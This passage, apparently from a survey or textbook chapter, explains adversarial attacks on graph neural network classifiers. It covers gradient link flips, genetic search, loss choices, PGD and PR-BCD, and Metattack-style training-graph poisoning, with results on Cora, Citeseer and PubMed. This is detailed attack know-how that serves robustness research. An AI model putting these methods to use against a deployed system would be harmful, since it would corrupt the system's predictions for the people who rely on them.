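This proof lets $\delta$ shrink to zero, so it describes the gradient, whereas an actual flip has $\delta=1$. For an actual flip, the addition still does more damage than the deletion if the right class leads by two or more neighbours, and the two do equal damage if it leads by one. With three neighbours against one, the addition lowers the confidence from 0.75 to 0.60 and the deletion lowers it to 0.67. The addition does 1.8 times as much damage, but its gradient is three times as large. With two against one, the addition's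 gradient is twice as large, although the flips do equal damage. At a tie, the gradients are equal in size but the deletion does more damage, as happened on the third flip of the worked example.

So the preference for between-class additions is partly real, at least while the target is safely classified. Attackers also favour additions because they have more of them to choose from. A typical Cora node has four links to delete and about 2,700 it could gain, so an attacker can search far more additions than deletions for the most damaging one.

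Nettack doesn't use link gradients and computes the effect of each flip exactly on its surrogate, but Wu and colleagues found that it also prefers adding links to removing them. In one of their examples, Nettack attacked a node with three links by removing a link to a similar paper and adding links to two papers that shared no words with it. *Structack* (2021) describes an attack that needs no information about the model and links nodes with low similarity and few or peripheral connections. It reports that such attacks can approach the performance of better-informed ones.

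Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023) compared additions with deletions more directly in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*. They used an explanation method to find the links that mattered most to a trained model's predictions. They then rewired at random among the nodes those links joined, adding links between classes and deleting links within classes. On Cora, a GCN misclassified 18.8% of test nodes before the attack, 35.5% when additions outnumbered deletions, and 30.4% when deletions outnumbered additions. On Citeseer the figures were 28.3%, 51.7% and 39.6%.

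The attacks that mostly added links changed the total number of links by less than 5%, and those that mostly deleted links changed it by far more. The total is a loose measure because additions and deletions cancel out. The comparison also depends on which nodes the explanation method selects. With a different method, the gap on Cora shrank to 0.7 percentage points (27.1% against 26.4%).

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the attack with a penalty that limited how far the share of same-class links could fall. On Cora, the unrestricted attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 81.7% to 68.7%, and the most restricted version cut it to 72.9%. The restricted attack kept about two-thirds of the damage, while the share of same-class links fell by 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.2.

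Bias in the estimate accounts for some of the rest, mainly at low-degree nodes with an unusually influential neighbour. Suppose a target averages the values 1, 2, −0.5 and −0.5, for a score of 0.5. Deleting the neighbour with feature 2 would lower the score to 0, while adding a node with feature −1.2 would lower it only to 0.16. But the gradient estimates a fall of 0.425 for the addition and 0.375 for the deletion, so the attack adds the link.

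### Following the gradient across the whole flip

One repair is to sample the slope at several points between 0 and 1 and average the results. With everything else in the graph fixed, the average over the whole path is exact:

$$\mathcal L(A_{uv}{=}1)-\mathcal L(A_{uv}{=}0)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{uv}}\,dA_{uv}.$$

This is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method for explaining neural networks that Wu and colleagues brought to graph attacks. They describe moving the whole adjacency matrix towards its current state, starting from all zeros to score deletions and from all ones to score additions. This would score every pair with the same few backward passes, but the path would run through graphs that look very different from the real one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, instead say the method needs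 several gradient calculations for each of the $N^2$ pairs, and object that this limits it to evasion attacks on small graphs.

Wu and colleagues checked the idea on one target by deleting each nearby link in turn and recording the change in the prediction. Most links made almost no difference. Integrated gradients with 20 steps gave similar results, while the plain gradient gave some importance to nearly every link. They then attacked 100 random nodes per dataset, using the derivative of the predicted class's score to choose flips. With the plain gradient, 4% of the targets on Cora, 6% on Citeseer and 4% on PolBlogs kept their correct label, compared with 0%, 1% and 1% with integrated gradients. The plain attack already succeeded so often that there was little room for improvement.

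AtkSE, an attack by Liu, Luo and colleagues, makes the integration practical by shortlisting the 64 pairs with the largest usable gradients and averaging each pair's gradient at five link values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1). In the first flip of the worked example, this average is −0.287, compared with a true change of −0.3 and a plain gradient of −0.375.

In the tests, attackers flipped 5% of the links before the victim trained. Removing the shortlist-and-integrate step raised a GCN victim's accuracy by 0.9 points on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs and by 1.3 points on Cora-ML. Correcting the error therefore lowered accuracy by about one more point, after the uncorrected attack had already lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 8 points.

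The gain is small partly because the attack still uses the plain gradient to choose the shortlist, which may leave out a deletion whose effect the gradient badly underestimates. Neither the integral nor the plain gradient accounts for the effect of retraining.

An attacker could also skip the integral and run the model once on each altered graph, which gives the exact change for that model. AtkSE saves passes by moving 16 candidate links at once and computing all 16 gradients together, so the 64 candidates take 20 forward and backward passes instead of 64 forward passes. Batching introduces a small error when two candidates in a batch share a node.

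When the attacker uses a surrogate model, other errors are just as large. Liu, Luo and colleagues trained the surrogate 500 times from random starting weights and compared the gradients of two links. The more damaging link had an average gradient of about 0.007 and the other about 0.004, but the values overlapped, so a single training run could rank them in the wrong order. Adding momentum, as MGA does, reduced this noise. Without it, the GCN's accuracy after the attack was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher.

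The choice of surrogate can matter more. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that averaging in a GCN surrogate makes nodes' vectors more alike, so its gradients carry less information about which nodes differ most. They built a surrogate that passes the original features forward alongside the averaged ones, and compared their attack with GraD, an earlier gradient attack with the same form of loss. Their attack lowered a GCN victim's accuracy by 2.7 points more than GraD on Cora, 6.8 more on Cora-ML and 0.1 more on Citeseer.

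### Measuring a link's strength without the gradient

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, score an added link from the averaging rule itself. Their "link noise" for a new link between target $u$ and node $v$ is

$$\mathrm{LN}(u,v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_u+1)(\tilde d_v+1)}}\cdot\Big(-\sum_c Z_{uc}\ln Z_{vc}\Big).$$

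The fraction is the weight the GCN gives the link after the flip, which is 0.26 in the example above, while the gradient uses 0.35. The bracket measures how much the surrogate's class probabilities differ between the two nodes. A link scores highly if it joins the target to a low-degree node that the surrogate classifies very differently. The measure covers only additions, and Fang and colleagues restrict it to homophilic graphs.

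They tested three attacks that use the score, on 1,000 targets per dataset. Each attack could add as many links as the target already had, and the victim's weights stayed fixed. The simplest attack adds the highest-scoring links all at once. The second uses the score only to shortlist five links per permitted flip, then tries each one on the surrogate and adds the best, repeating until the budget runs out. The strongest works the same way but also keeps the ten best partial sets of links at every step and extends each of them.

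| Victim: GCN | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 90.3% | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| Nettack | 90.4% | 83.4% | 96.8% |
| Highest link noise, all at once | 74.7% | 62.2% | 90.7% |
| Shortlist, then exact test | 93.6% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| Shortlist, ten partial sets | 96.8% | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The figures are the share of targets that each attack caused the GCN to misclassify. Link noise alone is a poor replacement for the gradient here, but it is useful for shortlisting flips to test exactly. Part of the advantage over Nettack comes from the surrogate, since Fang and colleagues used a GCN surrogate against a GCN victim, while Nettack used its linear one. Nettack beat their strongest attack on Cora and PubMed when the victim was the linear model, and also when it was a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

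The links their shortlist attacks chose almost never led to nodes of the target's own class. On PubMed, which has three classes, about 89% led to the class the model ranked second, but only about 31% did on Cora, which has seven. Connecting the target to the second-ranked class is therefore not always the most effective choice.

### When two flips work against each other

Even perfect estimates for individual flips would not give their combined effect. As in the worked example, each extra flip usually adds less than the one before. For one Cora target, Fang and colleagues found that the best single addition lowered the probability of the true class by 0.32 and the second-best by almost as much. Together they lowered it by 0.45, and the best set of three lowered it by 0.47. The best pair was the two best single additions, and the best three contained that pair, so a greedy attacker would have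 found all of them.

Two flips can also cancel each other. For example, a classifier might have two linear layers, each of which adds a node's own feature to its neighbours' features without averaging. The target $t$ has feature 0 and one neighbour $v$ with feature 4. An outside node $u$ has feature −1. The target's score is the sum of the features at the ends of all two-step walks from $t$, where a step may stay at the same node, so it is $2\times0+2\times4=8$.

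The attacker wants to lower the score. Linking $t$ to $u$ lowers it to 6. Linking $v$ to $u$ instead lowers it to 7, because $u$'s feature now reaches the target through $v$. Either flip alone therefore raises the attack loss. With both links, the three nodes form a triangle, and each node reaches the target by three walks. The score is then $3\times0+3\times4-3=9$, higher than at the start, because $v$'s large positive feature now also reaches the target through $u$.

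If the signs of all the features are reversed, each link alone raises the score from −8, but the two together lower it to −9. A greedy attacker would reject both links and never find the pair.

Recomputing the gradient after each flip, as FGA does, keeps the attacker from choosing both links of the cancelling pair, because the second no longer looks useful once the first is added. It doesn't help the attacker find links that work only in combination. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, looked for such interactions in a two-layer GCN on CoraML by sampling pairs of flips that share a node. For every node, they found several pairs whose joint effect had the opposite sign to their separate effects, and several single flips for which the gradient had the wrong sign. They did not report what share of pairs behave this way.

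### Searching without gradients

EvA is a genetic search, which improves a population of candidate attacks by recombining the best ones. Each candidate is a set of flips as large as the budget allows. The search starts with 1,024 random sets, in which every flip touches at least one node under attack. In each of 500 rounds, it applies each set to the graph, runs the victim model and records its accuracy. To make new sets, it repeatedly draws two at random, keeps the more damaging one as a parent, and splices pairs of parents together. It then replaces about 1% of the flips with random new ones that target nodes the model still classifies correctly.

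The search scores each set of flips as a whole, so the score includes the effect of interactions between them. It needs no derivative, so it can use accuracy as its objective, and it needs the victim's outputs but not its weights. It stores only the flips for each candidate, so its memory use grows with the budget rather than with the square of the number of nodes.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared EvA mainly with PR-BCD, a gradient attack that adjusts many candidate links at once. Across their experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more on average than the best earlier attack. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on CoraML, which was 81.1% before any attack. The GCN was trained without seeing the test nodes, and its weights stayed fixed. The budget is a percentage of the links that touch the attacked nodes.

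| Budget | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 76.4% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| EvA | 74.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |

Not all of that gap comes from the gradient's error. When the search used cross-entropy as its objective, accuracy at a 5% budget fell only to 72.5%, a weaker attack than PR-BCD. With accuracy as the objective, it fell to 54.0%, even with a cruder way of choosing new flips. An attack can keep raising cross-entropy by worsening predictions for nodes that the model already misclassifies, which doesn't lower accuracy. Much of EvA's success therefore comes from optimizing accuracy directly. Akhondzadeh and colleagues reply that PR-BCD already uses a loss designed to avoid this problem and still falls well short, and they suggest that it gets stuck in local optima.

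With a 10% budget, EvA and PR-BCD both made most of their flips at low-degree nodes, but EvA made more than PR-BCD at nodes with many links or a large classification margin. This difference would arise if PR-BCD overestimated the effect of adding edges at low-degree nodes, but it could also come from PR-BCD's loss, which flattens out for confidently classified nodes.

The clearest comparison for small budgets is a test on single CoraML nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues raised the budget one flip at a time, up to ten, until the target's label changed. They used a loss based on the classification margin to guide the search, because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1 and doesn't register partial progress. PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on 2. PR-BCD did better with one flip, but EvA did better from two onwards. This fits the account of interactions between flips, which can't occur when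 there is only one.

On ogbn-arxiv, the ordinary version of EvA no longer outperformed PR-BCD. With a 1% budget, EvA left accuracy at 66.9%, compared with 66.3% for PR-BCD. Dividing the target nodes into groups and attacking each group in turn lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1%, but it also made PR-BCD considerably stronger.

At its usual settings, EvA uses forward passes to evaluate $1{,}024\times500=512{,}000$ altered graphs in one attack, while PR-BCD takes 600 gradient steps. The difference in running time is much smaller, because EvA can combine many altered graphs into one large graph and process them together. On PubMed, the two attacks performed comparably when each had less than a minute. EvA kept improving with more time or memory, while PR-BCD hardly did.

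For someone testing their own model, a 10-point stronger attack is worth a few more minutes on a graphics card. An outsider attacking a deployed system would have to submit every altered graph to it, which takes half a million queries, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues accept that this can be unrealistic.

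## Choosing many flips at once

Unlike EvA, a gradient attacker can't use accuracy as its objective, because accuracy stays constant while a node's scores change and then jumps when its predicted label changes. To lower accuracy over many nodes with one shared budget, the attacker has to maximize a smooth loss instead.

When many target nodes share a budget, the loss determines which of them get the flips. The choice of loss matters little with a single target, since every flip is meant for that node. On Cora, a 5% budget is 271 flips, and a typical test set has 1,000 nodes. A GCN already misclassifies about 180 of them, so flips used on those gain nothing, and many of the others are classified too securely to be worth the flips needed to change their predictions.

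### Which nodes each loss favours

The classification margin of a node $v$ is the score of its true class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class, $m_v=S_{vy}-\max_{c\neq y}S_{vc}$, using the scores before the softmax. The model classifies the node correctly if the margin is positive.

Xu and colleagues attacked with cross-entropy, $-\ln Z_{vy}$ summed over nodes, and with a loss that they adapted from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers. In its simplest form, the Carlini-Wagner loss is

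$$\mathcal L_{\text{CW}}=\sum_v \min(-m_v,\,0).$$

The loss rises as a correctly classified node's margin shrinks and stops rising once the node is misclassified. Xu and colleagues computed the margin from probabilities and could set the stopping point at a margin slightly below zero.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, proposed two replacements. Masked cross-entropy averages the ordinary cross-entropy over $V^+$, the set of nodes that the model still classifies correctly. The tanh margin passes every node's margin through an S-shaped function:

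$$\mathcal L_{\text{MCE}}=\frac{1}{|V^+|}\sum_{v\in V^+}-\ln Z_{vy},\qquad \mathcal L_{\tanh}=\sum_v\tanh(-m_v).$$

The attacker's gradient for a link adds up contributions from all nodes, and each contribution is multiplied by the slope of the loss at that node. For a classifier with two classes, we can work out how much each loss rises per unit fall in the true class's score, leaving aside the averaging:

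| Margin | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the node with a margin of −3, which the model already gets badly wrong. The Carlini-Wagner loss ignores that node, but it gives a node classified correctly with 95% confidence the same weight as one at 62%, which is much easier to get misclassified. In the worst case, an attacker using this loss uses the whole budget on confident nodes and changes none of their labels. Masked cross-entropy ignores nodes that are already misclassified and gives more weight to the less confident of the two correct ones. The tanh margin concentrates on nodes on both sides of the decision boundary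 that are close to it.

Geisler and colleagues proved that, under two simplifying assumptions, it is best to attack the correctly classified nodes in order of margin, smallest first. They assumed that the neighbourhoods of attacked nodes don't overlap, and that the number of flips a node requires depends only on its margin and grows with it. This order is best because, if a plan attacks one node and skips another with a smaller margin, swapping the two requires no extra flips and misclassifies just as many nodes.

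The second assumption held well near the decision boundary. In a two-layer GCN on Cora ML, one flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins. The assumption is less safe farther from the boundary, where a node's degree also matters, because one new link barely changes the average at a node that already has a hundred links.

Masked cross-entropy follows this order exactly only when there are two classes. With seven, one node might have a probability of 30% for its true class and about 12% for each of the others, while a second node has 45% for its true class and 44% for another class. The second node is much closer to being misclassified, but masked cross-entropy gives the first more weight.

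To see which nodes the flips targeted, Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on a directed version of PubMed, where each flip affects exactly one node. The cross-entropy attack had a budget of 1% of the links and used much of it on nodes that were already misclassified. In some such runs, the loss rose steadily while accuracy fell for a few steps and then recovered almost to its original level.

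Changing the loss from cross-entropy to masked cross-entropy about doubled the drop in accuracy. On Cora ML, a GCN classified 82.7% of nodes correctly before the attack. A greedy attacker with a 5% budget lowered that to 77.1% with cross-entropy and to 71.3% with masked cross-entropy.

### Flip probabilities instead of flips

A greedy attacker rarely undoes a flip. Xu and colleagues avoided this by letting each flip variable $s_{uv}$ take any value between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the probability of flipping that pair of nodes. The GCN formula still works on the resulting graph, even though its links are fractional.

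Their attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Written for a loss that the attacker maximizes, one step is

$$s\leftarrow\Pi\big(s+\eta\,\nabla_s\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces its input with the nearest point that has all entries between 0 and 1 and a total of at most $\Delta$. Xu and colleagues took 200 such steps.

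The projection first clips every entry to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is then within the budget $\Delta$, no further step is needed. Otherwise, it returns to the unclipped values, subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every entry and clips again, with $\mu$ chosen so that the total equals $\Delta$. The subtraction is the same for every pair because each flip uses one unit of the budget.

Suppose there are four candidate pairs, a gradient step has produced the values $(0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1)$, and the budget is 1. The values add up to 2, so the attacker has to remove 1 in total. Taking 0.25 from each would push the last value below zero, and after clipping, the total would be $0.65+0.45+0.05=1.15$, still too high. With $\mu=0.3$ the values become $(0.6, 0.4, 0, -0.2)$, and clipping gives

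$$(0.6,\;0.4,\;0,\;0),$$

which adds up to exactly 1.

The attacker finds $\mu$ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the right value. This works because the total falls as $\mu$ rises. Here the interval runs from −0.9, where every entry clips to 1, to 0.9, where every entry clips to 0. Eleven halvings narrow it to less than 0.001.

After the last step, the attacker must turn the probabilities into whole flips. Xu and colleagues drew each flip independently with its probability. The projection limits only the expected number of flips, so a sample can exceed the budget. If the budget is one flip and two candidate flips have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the sample contains both with probability $0.6\times0.4=24\%$, exactly one 52% of the time, and neither 24% of the time.

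Xu and colleagues therefore drew 20 samples, discarded any that exceeded the budget, and kept the most damaging of the rest. When the expected number of flips equals a whole-number budget, each sample exceeds it less than half the time, so the chance that all 20 do is below one in a million. Geisler and colleagues guaranteed a valid candidate by replacing the first sample with the $\Delta$ node pairs of highest probability.

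A graph with fractional links isn't the same as an average over the sampled graphs, so the loss the attacker has been raising can differ from the loss after sampling. In the one-layer classifier used earlier, linking the target to a −1 node lowered its score from 0.5 to 0.2. Half a link gives a score of $1.5/4.5=0.33$, while a link that is present half the time gives 0.35 on average. The gap is small here, but Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring it.

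In return, the attacker can revise an earlier decision about a pair. It also computes the gradient at each step with the other promising pairs already partly flipped and the pair itself at its current fractional value. This should reduce the errors that come from taking the gradient only at 0 or 1, and it partly accounts for interactions between flips.

### Greedy and relaxed attacks compared

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on a GCN with fixed weights, trained on 140 labelled nodes in Cora and 120 in Citeseer. The attacker could change 5% of the links. They compared the attack with a greedy one, which flips one pair at a time using the gradient with fixed weights, and with DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), a baseline that randomly removes links within classes and adds links between them.

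| Misclassified test nodes | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 27.8% | 37.1% |

On Cora, the greedy attack raised the error rate by 7.0 points and PGD with cross-entropy raised it by 9.8, or 40% more. DICE barely raised it, although it makes the kinds of change that gradient-based attacks tend to make, so the choice of particular links matters a lot.

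That advantage for PGD shrinks or reverses with a better loss. The table gives the accuracy that Geisler and colleagues measured for a GCN on Cora ML after attacks with a 5% budget:

| Loss | Greedy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Tanh margin | 71.7% | 72.6% |

Masked cross-entropy greatly improved the greedy attack but hardly helped PGD. Geisler and colleagues traced this to the projection. Once the flip probabilities fill the budget, every step subtracts $\mu$ from all of them, and only pairs with a large enough gradient keep their probability. When the model misclassifies a node, the masked loss gives its flips no gradient, but the subtraction continues. After a few steps those flips have lost so much probability that the model classifies the node correctly again, the gradient returns,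 and the cycle repeats. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same problem. In one of their runs with it, accuracy oscillated around 70% after the first 25 steps.

The tanh margin loss avoids the cycle because its gradient stays large just past the decision boundary and fades only once the model misclassifies the node by a safe margin. This matters less for a greedy attack, which flips whole edges and doesn't undo them.

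The best loss also depends on the budget and the model under attack. Geisler and colleagues found that a loss giving more weight to confident nodes could do better at very large budgets, presumably because an attacker who can change nearly every node's prediction should start with the hardest nodes. When they transferred the graphs PGD had altered from a GCN to Soft Median GDC, a defended model that limits the influence of outlying neighbours, cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 74.5% at a 10% budget, compared with 75.8% for the tanh margin.

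### Searching a random block of pairs

PGD stores a probability for every pair of nodes, so it has the same memory problem as FGA. Geisler and colleagues extrapolated that such attacks would need about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of memory on a citation graph of 111 million papers.

Their answer, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), keeps only a random block of $b$ pairs in memory and treats every other pair as unflipped. Each round has four steps:

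1. Run the model on the original links plus the fractional flips in the block.
2. Compute the gradient for the pairs in the block only, and take a step.
3. Project the block onto the budget, as in PGD.
4. Discard the pairs whose probability has fallen to zero, and draw random new pairs in their place.

If fewer than half the pairs have fallen to zero, the attacker discards the lower half by probability instead, so the search keeps getting new pairs. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the remaining ones with a shrinking step size, and samples whole flips. The extra memory grows with the size of the block, which has to be larger than the budget but can be a tiny fraction of all pairs.

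The greedy version, GR-BCD, also draws a random block in each round. It flips the pairs in that block that have the largest usable gradients, and it spreads the budget evenly over the rounds. It needs no step size, and its block can be smaller than the budget. Its weakness is that it seldom reverses a flip.

A block can cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs in a large graph. On ogbn-arxiv, a block of a million pairs holds 0.007% of the 14.3 billion, and 400 blocks with no overlap would still cover less than 3%. The search can still work because an attacker doesn't need the single best pair. For most fragile nodes, many nodes of another class would do nearly as much damage as the best one. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD matched the dense attack over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though extra rounds could partly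 make up for a small block.

On Cora ML they compared all four attacks with a budget of 10% of the links, using masked cross-entropy for the greedy attacks and the tanh margin for the others:

| Attack on a GCN | Pairs searched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.7% |
| Greedy | all | 64.1% |
| GR-BCD | random blocks | 62.2% |
| PGD | all | 66.2% |
| PR-BCD | random blocks | 64.5% |

All four attacks lower accuracy by at least 16 points, and their final accuracies differ by only 4 points, from 62% to 66%. In this test, searching blocks made the attack slightly stronger, lowering accuracy by another point or two.

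When they transferred the altered graphs to eight other architectures, the two relaxed attacks did more damage than the two greedy ones on five of the eight. On PPRGo, an undefended model, for instance, PGD and PR-BCD left accuracy at about 70%, compared with over 72% for the greedy pair. So the greedy attack's small lead on the GCN may come partly from fitting that model more closely.

On ogbn-arxiv, training a GCN for 500 rounds and attacking it for another 500 together took under two minutes. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly what a model achieves by ignoring the links. These accuracies are upper bounds on the models' robustness, because a better search, such as EvA's, can find more damaging flips within the same budget. Geisler and colleagues also used PR-BCD on single targets, with budgets scaled to the target's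 degree.

### Poisoning and the gradient through training

All of these attacks assume that the victim's weights stay fixed. If the owner retrains on the altered graph, the weights change, and the attacker may be able to exploit this change.

A classifier with a single weight $w$ shows how. A node's score is $w$ times the mean feature of the node and its neighbours, and the classifier assigns class A if the score is positive. Training starts at $w=0$ and takes one gradient step on a single labelled node of class A. With a loss equal to minus the score and a learning rate of 1, that step sets $w$ to the mean feature of the labelled node and its neighbours. The labelled node and its one neighbour both have feature $+1$, so $w=1$, and the classifier puts every node with a positive mean in class A.

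Now the attacker links the labelled node to three nodes with feature $-1$. That node's mean becomes $(2-3)/5=-0.2$, so training gives $w=-0.2$. The classifier then mislabels every class A node with a positive mean, including nodes whose links the attacker never touched. With the weight held fixed, the gradient for those untouched nodes with respect to the added links is exactly zero, so an attacker using FGA's kind of gradient on them would never have considered those links.

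Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, included the effect of training in the gradient. Their attack, usually known as Metattack, treats the graph as though it were a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate. The attacker trains a surrogate for $T$ steps, with $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A)$, and then differentiates the attack loss through the whole run:

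$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA},\qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A).$$

The first term is the ordinary link gradient. The second adds up the effects that changing the link would have had on every training step. Their sum is the meta-gradient.

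From there, the attacker chooses and makes one flip as in FGA, trains a new surrogate from random weights, and repeats. Zügner and Günnemann used the linear surrogate from Nettack and trained it for 100 steps per flip. A 5% budget on Cora-ML is 399 flips, so the attack has to run and backpropagate through nearly 40,000 training steps. For each run, it also has to keep the weights from every step in memory. With only 10 training steps per flip, the attack could still lower the victims' accuracy significantly.

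The attacker doesn't know the test labels. In Meta-Train, the attacker raises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the reasoning that a model with a high training error will probably do badly on other nodes too. In Meta-Self, the attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as true labels, and raises the loss on those nodes.

Zügner and Günnemann also tried substitutes for the meta-gradient that need less computation. The simplest, which they call first-order, ignores the effect of training by dropping the second term. Another sums the ordinary link gradients from all training steps without differentiating through the steps. In the table, each attack could change 5% of the links before a GCN was trained on the altered graph, with 10% of the nodes labelled.

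| Misclassified nodes | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Summed gradients, training labels | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

The first-order attack had hardly any effect, and DICE beat it on all three graphs, although DICE could see every true label. Meta-Self did the most damage to the GCN on every graph. The summed gradients came close to Meta-Train while using far fewer computing resources, and they also worked on PubMed.

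In another test, Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the links in Cora-ML. A GCN trained on the clean graph had 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the altered one. A GCN trained on the altered graph had only 52% accuracy on the clean graph, so the attack worked almost entirely by corrupting the training.

About 81% of Meta-Self's flips added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. DICE also joins nodes of different classes but does far less damage, and Zügner and Günnemann left open why Meta-Self's links are so harmful. In the one-weight example, the harm came from links at the labelled node, so Meta-Self's links plausibly do their damage partly by corrupting the few nodes that the model learns from.

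An attack that is stronger against fixed weights can be weaker after retraining. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Cora with fixed weights, Meta-Self raised the error rate to 22.7%, and the greedy attack raised it to 25.2%. They also built an attack for models that are retrained on the altered graph, which alternates between updating the flip probabilities and updating the weights to fit that graph. With retraining, this attack reached 30.8% on Cora, compared with 29.6% for Meta-Self, but it did no better than Meta-Self on Citeseer. They cautioned that their retrained weights might be poor to begin with, which would inflate the error rates.

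In *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann combined PR-BCD's block search with gradients taken through training. They trained on 20 labelled nodes per class, tested on 10% of the nodes, and gave each attack a budget of 5% of the edges. They also tested an attack that splits its budget between changing the graph before training (poisoning) and changing it again afterwards (evasion).

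| GCN accuracy | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 68% | 41% | 40% | 38% |
| Cora | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| PubMed | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |

These drops are far larger than those on Cora ML above, largely because the attacker has fewer nodes to target. Five percent of Cora's links is about 264 flips, almost one for each of the roughly 271 test nodes. The budget may have been twice that, since their table of datasets counts every link in both directions. When Erdogan and colleagues enlarged the test set, evasion became much harder, but poisoning weakened less because one corrupted training run affects every test node.

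Poisoning does the most damage on PubMed, where only 60 of 19,717 nodes have labels. But its effect depends on the test nodes being in the graph during training. When Erdogan and colleagues added Cora's test nodes only after training, poisoning lowered accuracy from 75% to 68%, while evasion lowered it to 42%.

### Spending a poisoning budget well

Meta-Self uses cross-entropy, so it has the same weakness as the evasion attacks that use it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) described this weakness in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, using the probability $Z_{vy}$ that the model gives to a node's assumed label. The derivative of $-\ln Z_{vy}$ with respect to $Z_{vy}$ has size $1/Z_{vy}$, so a node at 0.1 gets a weight of 10 and a node at 0.4 gets 2.5. Each flip that lowers an already low probability raises the node's weight further,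 so the attacker keeps returning to the same nodes.

Their attack, GraD, multiplies each node's loss by its current probability, treated as a constant, which cancels the factor $1/Z_{vy}$. The attacker then lowers the sum of the probabilities of the assumed labels. If we measure weights against the score, as in the first table of this section, a node's weight becomes $Z_{vy}(1-Z_{vy})$, which is highest at 0.5. The node at 0.4 now gets a weight of 0.24, and the node at 0.1 gets 0.09.

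With two classes, the probability of the true class is $\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(m_v/2)\big)$, so lowering it is the same as raising a tanh margin stretched to twice the width. The two groups arrived at nearly the same loss, one for attacks on a model with fixed weights and the other for attacks where the model is retrained.

Liu and colleagues tested GraD with a 5% budget against a GCN trained on the altered graph. GraD lowered the model's accuracy more than Meta-Self did on all four datasets: 71.4% against 75.8% on Cora, 75.0% against 76.2% on Cora-ML, 55.8% against 60.4% on Citeseer and 69.5% against 75.8% on PolBlogs. GraD's altered graphs also contained fewer nodes at either extreme of confidence, as expected from the argument about wasted flips. Meta-Self did slightly more damage in one case, against a different type of model, GraphSage, on PolBlogs.

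Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, argue that two weaknesses remain. The assumed labels are all-or-nothing, so a node that the clean surrogate classifies with 51% confidence counts as much as one it classifies with 99%. The labels also come from the clean graph, so they fit the altered graph less and less as the attack goes on.

Their attack, MetaDist, replaces the labels with the full class probabilities from a "teacher", a surrogate trained on the clean graph. The "student" is the surrogate that the attacker retrains on the altered graph after each flip. If the teacher gives a node the probabilities $P_{vc}$ and the student gives it $Q_{vc}$, the attacker raises

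$$\mathcal L_{\text{RKL}}=\sum_v\sum_c Q_{vc}\ln\frac{Q_{vc}}{P_{vc}},$$

known as the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the student comes to favour classes that the teacher considers unlikely. After each flip, the teacher also takes one small training step using the student's gradient, so that its predictions keep up with the changing graph without becoming identical to the student's.

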